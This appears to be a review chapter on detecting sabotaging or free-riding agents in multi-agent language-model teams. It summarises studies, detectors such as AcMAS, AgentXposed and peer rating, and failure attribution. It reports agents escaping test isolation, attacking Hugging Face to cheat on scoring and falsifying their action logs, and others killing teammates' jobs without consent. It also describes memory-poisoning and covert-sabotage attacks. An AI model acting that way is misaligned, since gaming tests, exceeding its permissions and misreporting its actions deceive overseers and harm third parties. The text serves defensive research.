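In half of the episodes, the loyal agents had stronger instructions to work out who was causing a breakdown and confront that player directly. Teams with a Disruptor then served 4.8 soups instead of 2.7, and teams with a Misallocator served 6.5 instead of 5.0. Output hardly changed for teams with a Reneger. But teams with no bad member dropped from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Their agents mistook ordinary delays for failures, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

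The accusation threshold from the previous section applies here too. Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 is a Disruptor and $1-p$ the probability that it is loyal. The stronger instructions gain 2.1 soups in one case and lose 3.0 in the other, so they are worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{3.0}{3.0 + 2.1} \approx 0.59.$$

A team that already had good reason to suspect sabotage might use them, but they would be a poor default.

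The benefit of the stronger instructions is uncertain because the paper gives two different averages for the Disruptor's teams under the mild instructions, 2.7 soups in this comparison and 4.7 in the results above. If 4.7 is right, the stronger instructions barely helped. The harm to loyal teams is more certain, since both of their averages under the mild instructions, 8.0 and 7.4, are well above their 5.0 under the stronger ones.

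### Teammates who work for different people

Three of the four cooks always wanted the same soup, but agents that work for different people may share no mission and still depend on each other because they use the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such groups in 77 scenarios and compared them with a single agent that served everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of computing jobs, and the jobs shared an overnight budget too small to run them all. The agents could start their own jobs and stop anyone's. When one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 served all the researchers, it achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate copies achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

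Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. Among agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 66% to 10%. An idle agent also neglects its own user's jobs, so it has no obvious gain from idling, though a monitor might take it for a free-rider. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs came first. In groups of Claude agents, adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every group size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent.

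Other agents did too much. Those using GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. By the payoff definition, an agent that kills a cheap job to make room for a valuable one doesn't defect if the total rises, though the owner of the cheap job may see it differently. (The comparison between companies needs independent confirmation. Two of the three researchers did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the third works there, and a Claude model judged whether the agents had consented.)

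Agents can also fail their group when they have all the facts about a case. In another setting, patients' agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the facts about some patients arrived over several calls. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient in time, the agent that acted last had all the facts. The agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions, including a rule against passing urgent patients on to alternatives, raised the success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. An observer who blamed the missed appointments on indifference would probably have been wrong, because the same agents did well once they knew what the clinic wanted.

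Paliskara and colleagues measured what the groups achieved, and not whether the agents could tell which of them was causing the trouble.

### How much damage one agent can do

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also measure damage rather than detection in their simulations. Four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds, and the researchers make one of them uncooperative. The table shows how long the resource lasted and how often agents took more than it could sustain. Figures for teams with an uncooperative member are averages over the six types of behaviour described earlier.

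| Model | Rounds, all cooperative | Rounds, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0% | 80.0% |

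When everyone cooperated, only the two GPT models kept the resource going for all 12 rounds in every run. The Mistral 7B agents ruined it in the first round with or without a bad member, so a collapse is not evidence that one of them is disloyal.

Overuse can be just as misleading. It was 34% both in fully cooperative teams using Llama 3.3 70B and in GPT-4.1-mini teams with an uncooperative member. Cooperative GPT-4.1-mini agents never took too much, so any overuse in a GPT-4.1-mini team is strong evidence of a bad teammate, while overuse in a Llama team may just be poor judgement. A monitor therefore needs a baseline for how well a loyal agent using the same model would manage, much as robot A needs one for how many boxes a loyal robot would carry in D's aisle.

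The software that planned the uncooperative agent's behaviour favoured plans whose messages a language model had estimated would be hard to detect, but the experiment didn't measure whether the real teammates became suspicious. Agents that made promises they planned to break took longer to ruin the resource than agents that simply took too much, which would have given an alert team more time to respond.

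### Free-riding without instructions to do so

The bad cooks and greedy fishers followed instructions to misbehave. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do when nobody tells them to be selfish or cooperative. Seven agents using the same model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the seven. Each contributed token thus returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ to the agent that contributed it.

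The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution | Share of free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

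The o1 and o3-mini models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. None of the four conventional models they tested free-rode, but neither did o3-mini at medium effort, although it contributed only about half its tokens. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

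The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so an agent that kept its tokens was free-riding but not neglecting an assigned mission. Agents explicitly told to maximise the group's total might behave differently.

The reasoning models sometimes wrote down their motive. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A monitor that could read such notes would have far better evidence than one that saw only the contribution. The other agents saw only actions and results, with new, random identifiers in every round, so they could react to low contributions but couldn't track who kept making them.

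Agents could respond to free-riders by joining a group that allowed sanctions. For one token, a member could give another member one token or take away three. People in an earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas the agents of every model rewarded more often than they punished. Rewards leave the group's total unchanged, while each punishment destroys four tokens. In the run with o3-mini at high effort, contributions should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens per round, but the agents averaged 37. They would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably explains why they fell short of 47.5, so this group would have been better off tolerating free-riders.

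In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini) write strategies for a similar game. They told each model to make half its strategies selfish and half serve the group. Players learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They could respond to free-riding by no longer cooperating, but this hurt loyal players as much as the free-riders. The researchers then simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. This shows how free-riders may take over a team that can't identify them, but not that the models are selfish by inclination, because the researchers asked for the selfish strategies.

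### Asking agents about their own part

A team could also ask each member how much of a failure was its own fault. This would help if agents had accurate self-models and reported them honestly.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg et al., 2026) tested a related question with 400 pairs of agents. Each agent chose how far to go for food. Going further brought more reward but a greater risk from a predator. The midpoint of the pair's choices determined the result, which they shared equally. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had done the same task.

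Okada and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to its partner's reward, and checked whether this predicted how self-servingly the participant claimed credit and avoided blame. In people the correlation was −0.25, so those who cared more about their partner tended to judge responsibility more fairly. In the agents it was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, when they controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They warn against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight.

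Self-reports wouldn't have revealed much about the people either, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. An agent did take more responsibility when it had made the riskier choice, and this effect was about as strong as in people. The reports therefore reflected the agent's last action but were little help in predicting how far it would accommodate its partner. In the storeroom, D might truthfully accept the blame for a late truck without being any more likely to help B in the next hour. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold, so other models may behave differently.

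### When most of the team deviates

So far the bad teammate has mostly been one among several loyal ones. In July 2026, the proportions were reversed in an incident at OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents should have worked in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test scored them, so that they could cheat on it. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so the figures are approximate.)

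Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's search for ways to cheat, and they were inclined to help their peers. Some did the opposite of free-riding by risking failure on their own test to gather information for the others.

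Whether such agents are loyal depends on which team's mission the monitor uses to judge them. The attackers defected if the mission was the test that OpenAI set, but if it was the project on the message board, they were doing their part and the agents that stayed out were withholding effort.

Comparing agents with their peers would single out the ones that stayed out. Take the lowest figure that fits METR's account, with 480 attackers and 53 abstainers. Each abstainer behaved differently from 480 others, and each attacker from only 53. A majority vote would go against the abstainers, and so would the rule of suspecting whichever agent contradicts the most teammates. A detector that flagged the most unusual tenth of the group would flag the 53 abstainers and no attackers, so every accusation of joining the attack would be false. (The abstainers weren't necessarily blameless, since much of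 the activity on the board concerned other ways to cheat.)

The same reversal can happen without an attack. If A, B and C each carry 6 boxes an hour to save their batteries and D carries 20, D stands out. In the sixteen-member groups of Sonnet 5 agents that shared a computing budget, only about one agent in ten ever acted, so a monitor looking for unusual behaviour would have flagged the agents that were working.

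A standard that doesn't depend on the other agents avoids this problem. If A knows that a loyal carrier should deliver about 20 boxes, it can recognise three free-riders as easily as one. The agents in the July incident had such a standard, because they knew the limits of their assignment, but most joined anyway. A monitor drawn from the same group might well have joined too.

An outside monitor would have had to treat the agents' records with caution, because METR found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases it found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. The agents also had trouble knowing who had posted a message, since anyone on the board could use any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but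 at least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

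## Detectors added to teams of language-model agents

Accusations slowed the loyal cooks in the kitchen experiment, but a separate detector can watch a team without taking part in the work. It can also be independent of the team's members, which matters if most of them have joined an attack.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent language-model systems. Some defences control who may join and with what authority, who can influence whom, or where information may go. Others, including detectors, observe a running team and intervene when something looks wrong. In most of this work, the attacker plants a hostile member or feeds false information to a loyal one.

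What a detector can tell apart depends on its evidence and on what it knows about the team.

| Evidence | What the detector must know | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Message content | The task, and what a loyal member in each role would say | Open sabotage from normal work, but seldom a lie from an honest mistake. A free-rider that writes normal messages passes |
| Who influences whom | Who sends messages to whom, and often in what order | An error that spreads from one that stays local, but not an attack from a fault |
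| Measured contribution | What the team would have achieved without each member | A harmful member from an idle one, but not a free-rider from a broken agent |
| Peer ratings | Which raters are competent and honest | Good work from bad, but not the reason for bad work |
| Internal activations | What the model's internal state looks like during normal work | Unusual processing from usual, but not an attack from an unfamiliar task |

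Messages are the easiest evidence to collect, and agents occasionally state a motive outright in them. But Yang and colleagues cite work in which true statements led a group to a false conclusion, and other work in which compromised agents coordinated through messages that looked harmless. Detection also depends on where the detector is placed. A detector attached to a single agent can monitor that agent's neighbours closely but misses harm that spreads further, while one that monitors the whole team may have only coarse logs and relies on whoever keeps them.

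### Graphs of messages and internal states

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard represent a team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. G-Safeguard learns from graphs in which the malicious agents are labelled, while BlindGuard learns without labels. Both assume a *synchronous* team, in which all agents work in common rounds. In an *asynchronous* team, each agent works whenever it has a task and messages arrive at irregular times, so the graph no longer resembles the ones the detector learned from.

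AcMAS, the method in *When Agents Go Rogue*, ignores the graph and examines each agent separately. A language model passes text through many layers of computation, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. AcMAS takes the final layer's list, $h$, at the last word or word fragment of an agent's response. It scales every list to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and averages the lists from $M$ responses in normal runs. The distance of a new response from this average is

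$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

AcMAS flags the agent if the distance $\delta$ is above 0.12. Suppose the lists had only two numbers (real ones have thousands) and the average was (1, 0). A response at (0.99, 0.14) has a distance of 0.01 and passes, while one at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2 and is flagged. Computing the average requires only normal runs, but the researchers used labelled examples of attacked agents to choose the threshold.

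The tests covered three kinds of attack, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. Some agents received false statements written in the style of ordinary text, some received misleading tool output, and some had false entries in their memory. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged agents that were under attack with the share of attacked agents that the detector flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. Each cell gives the synchronous score followed by the asynchronous score.

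| Attack and task | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text, common-sense questions | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.35 |
| False text, arithmetic | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| Misleading tool output | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| False memories, PoisonRAG test | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| False memories, questions needing several facts | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.32 |

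*When Agents Go Rogue* reports that AcMAS leads by 0.55 in asynchronous teams, measured from a score of 0.38, which is about the average of the two graph methods. Its lead over G-Safeguard, the better of the two, is still very large at 0.50.

AcMAS flagged 4% to 7% of loyal agents, compared with 45% to 50% for G-Safeguard in asynchronous teams. But in the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 5% meant that only 16% of flagged agents were guilty, because defectors were rare. AcMAS also checks every response. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a loyal agent that responds 20 times has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

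The memory tests leave some doubt about what AcMAS detected. In the paper's example, the attacked agents had extra passages and instructions to convince the others of their answers, while the ordinary agents had neither. The activations may therefore partly reflect these instructions. Giving some loyal agents true passages and the same instructions would show how much the instructions affect the activations.

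### Restoring an agent instead of removing it

After flagging an agent, AcMAS moves its activations part of the way back towards the normal average and has it write the response again. The size of the move depends on the distance:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12},$$

with $\lambda$ never above 1. For the response at (0.8, 0.6), $\lambda$ is 0.35. The corrected state is about (0.87, 0.39), and its distance from the average is 0.09, below the threshold.

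AcMAS restores agents instead of removing them because many teams can't function without them. In one example, three agents have to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One identifies Tolkien, another looks up his birthplace, and the last names the country. The second agent has a false memory that Tolkien was born in England. If a detector removes this agent, nobody supplies a birthplace and the team can't answer. With AcMAS, the agent goes back to answering Bloemfontein, and the team answers South Africa.

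The normal average contains nothing about Tolkien, so the correct answer presumably comes from what the model learned in training. Correction might not help if an agent's memory held the only record of a fact, such as which aisle is blocked this morning.

On the questions needing several facts, a team that wasn't under attack gave exactly the right answer 62.1% of the time. Under attack, this fell to 4.4%, then recovered to 35.5% when G-Safeguard removed the agents it flagged and to 61.9% with AcMAS. Better detection doesn't explain all of AcMAS's advantage, because in another test, when the researchers kept its detector but removed the flagged agents, the share of tasks completed fell from 98% to 68%.

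Correction also makes a false accusation less harmful. Rewriting a response takes about 12% of the time the model needs to produce one, and an agent just over the threshold is corrected only slightly. Under the rule for when to act on suspicion, a team can therefore correct an agent on much weaker evidence than it would need to remove it.

AcMAS depends on the team doing familiar work. When the researchers built the average from common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools, it flagged every loyal agent. Adding 200 normal responses from the new task to the original 100 cut false alarms to 16%. A new average built from scratch would have needed only 50 to 100 responses. In the storeroom, a similar detector might flag D on its first day at the returns desk.

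AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, which a team has if it runs an open model on its own computers but not if it rents a closed model over the internet. The researchers argue that many teams will keep private or simple jobs on local models, where AcMAS could protect them. In their tests, all the agents in a team used the same model. They didn't test free-riders, so it is unclear whether withholding effort would change an agent's activations enough for AcMAS to detect.

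### Agents that hide their intentions

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect hostile agents from their conversation alone. Their detector, AgentXposed, has a language model score each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty. If an agent's scores change by more than 1 point on average, the detector asks it follow-up questions designed to bring out contradictions.

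The researchers planted one hostile agent in each team. The table gives F1 scores for four kinds of covert behaviour. In a layered team, agents at one level plan and others carry out or check the work. A centralised team has a coordinator, and in a decentralised team all the agents discuss the problem as equals.

| What the hostile agent did | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
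| Argued for a plausible but worse answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Shifted the team to a different question | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Presented false information as accepted fact | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Slowed the team with needless detail | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Agents that did not try to hide were easier to detect, and the detector scored above 0.89 on them in centralised teams. With covert agents, between 16% and 25% of the detector's accusations were against loyal agents.

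The detector missed delaying agents most often, finding only 56% of them in decentralised teams. These agents barely reduced the accuracy of the team's answers, so their messages contained little that was wrong. However, decentralised teams with a delaying agent used 68% more text on one set of questions. Counting the text each member causes the team to produce might therefore help detect delaying agents where a personality profile doesn't, although it could also wrongly flag a careful reviewer.

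AgentXposed measures how far an agent moves from its own early behaviour. An agent that was disloyal from the start is therefore compared with its own disloyal behaviour, so detecting it may depend heavily on the follow-up questions. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and newer models may be better at both hiding disloyalty and detecting it.

Xie and colleagues also compared removing a flagged agent with reminding it of its role and task. Removal raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. In programming tasks, removal lowered accuracy, but reminders raised it by 2 to 4 points. As in the Tolkien example, removal probably lowered accuracy because the team lost the useful work the agent could have done.

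### Can the members rate each other?

A detector could collect team members' opinions of each other's work instead of judging the work directly. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 420 questions, answer them all and rate each other's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers also used questions with known answers to check whether such ratings matched accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, a model's average rating from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the ratings models gave themselves. On arithmetic problems, the correlation for peer ratings was 0.87.

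This supports asking teammates about D before asking D about itself. But the correlations compare averages over hundreds of answers, so they don't show that peers can judge a single answer reliably. Some judges gave much higher scores than others, and the model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random. The researchers reduced these effects by shuffling the answers and hiding the models' names.

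No model in this study had a reason to lie, but an impostor could lower a loyal teammate's score by rating it unfairly. In a team of four, three teammates rate agent D. If two loyal teammates give D an 8 and an impostor gives it a 1, the average is 5.7. Using the median instead would keep D's score at 8, but that fails if two of the three raters are working together.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) examines individual answers in a conversation. An agent answered a question, saw six simulated peer responses and answered again. Language-model judges then rated the second answer twice, once on its own and once alongside the peer responses.

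The peers changed the agent's answer. On questions about common misconceptions, a classifier's average estimate that the agent's answer supported a particular false claim was 14.2% without peers and 32.6% when all six peers made the claim. It was 9.0% when all six gave the correct answer. Rating an agent by its final answer can therefore mean blaming it for an error its teammates introduced.

Seeing the conversation also changed the ratings, even though the answer was identical. One judge gave higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four others did the opposite, and one showed almost no effect on these questions. Even without the conversation, the four smaller judges agreed only weakly with each other (0.235, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

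These judges also had trouble recognising correct answers, rating known correct ones 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could see the official answer. A monitor that flagged every answer rated below 4 would have wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the correct ones.

The two studies used different models and measures, so their figures don't contradict each other. Averages over many answers can be accurate even when single ratings are noisy. A team could use peer ratings to decide which members to rely on over a month, but it should be much more careful about using a single rating to accuse a member of sabotaging one job. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges rate an answer before they see the conversation, then report whether the conversation changes their rating. This would at least show the team when a rating depends on what the other members said.

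### Finding the cause after a failure

If nobody notices a bad member in time, the team can still search its log afterwards. *Failure attribution* means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Much of this work builds on Who&When, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The best method they tested named the right agent about half the time and the right step far less often. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes the benchmark as containing 184 logs, 126 from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from one system built by hand. Human experts discussed each log until they agreed on the cause. The basic methods give a language model the whole log at once, take it through the log step by step, or repeatedly ask it which half contains the error.

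*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest critical error that caused the failure. This definition suits an agent that does something wrong better than one that fails to act. If D never warns the others about a blocked aisle, the log has no obvious step to blame.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error passes from one step to the next. It reports better step accuracy than the methods it compares on both parts of the Who&When benchmark, though all of them remain much better at identifying the agent than the step. One variant, in which a language model screens for errors directly, identified the agent in 53.45% of the hand-built system's logs and the step in 18.97%. There are only 58 of these logs, so 18.97% means 11 correct steps. Chance could easily move that figure by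 ten points in either direction, so small differences between methods on this part mean little.

Some researchers also count a prediction as correct if it falls within a few steps of the right one, as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) does. A nearby step is close enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but it may belong to a different agent.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the poor results to the benchmarks' assumption that every failure has a single cause. If C sends an ambiguous order and D carries it out without asking, two people could reasonably blame different robots. On this view, a method can give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong. The objection is strongest for natural failures, where experts have to choose a cause in hindsight.

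A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids much of that problem by creating the failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers take a successful run, insert one error and keep the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and other agents might still share the blame for not catching them. *BLADE* (2026) removes information that would reveal where the errors were inserted. It also withholds the correct answer to the task, which a team investigating a real failure often wouldn't have. Guerra and colleagues' judges had difficulty without the official answers, which suggests that withholding them makes the test considerably harder.

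Who&When Pro also labels each failure with one of 18 kinds of error, such as mistakes in planning, reasoning or checking. These labels describe the error but not the agent's motive. If D approves faulty code, a method could correctly identify D and the step without showing whether D misunderstood the code, skipped reading it to save effort or wanted it to fail.

### What existing tests leave out

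Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty observe the full record of a run, but only one of these also records which events depended on which. Without that information, a log may show that one agent sent a false message and another later made a mistake, but not whether the second agent had used the message. To establish a cause, Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with the suspected link changed or removed.

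Team membership is fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two allow only limited additions, so the tests provide little evidence about teams that strangers can join. There, a detector has to identify whether a new member is an impostor it already removed, now using another name, and it may have no record of how that member normally behaves.

Free-riding receives little attention, partly because of how the field defines security failures. Yang and colleagues count lower accuracy or changed behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated protection. An agent that does half its share but leaks nothing and stays within its permissions may fall outside that definition, even if it makes the team much less useful. To detect free-riders, a designer would have to state how much work each role owes and test the detector on agents that do less.

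Recovery is also less well tested than detection. Suppose D has falsely written in the shared memory that the east door is locked. If the team removes D but leaves the entry, B will keep taking the long way round. C may already have copied the entry into tomorrow's plan. The team has to find and correct every copy, including those that loyal members made.
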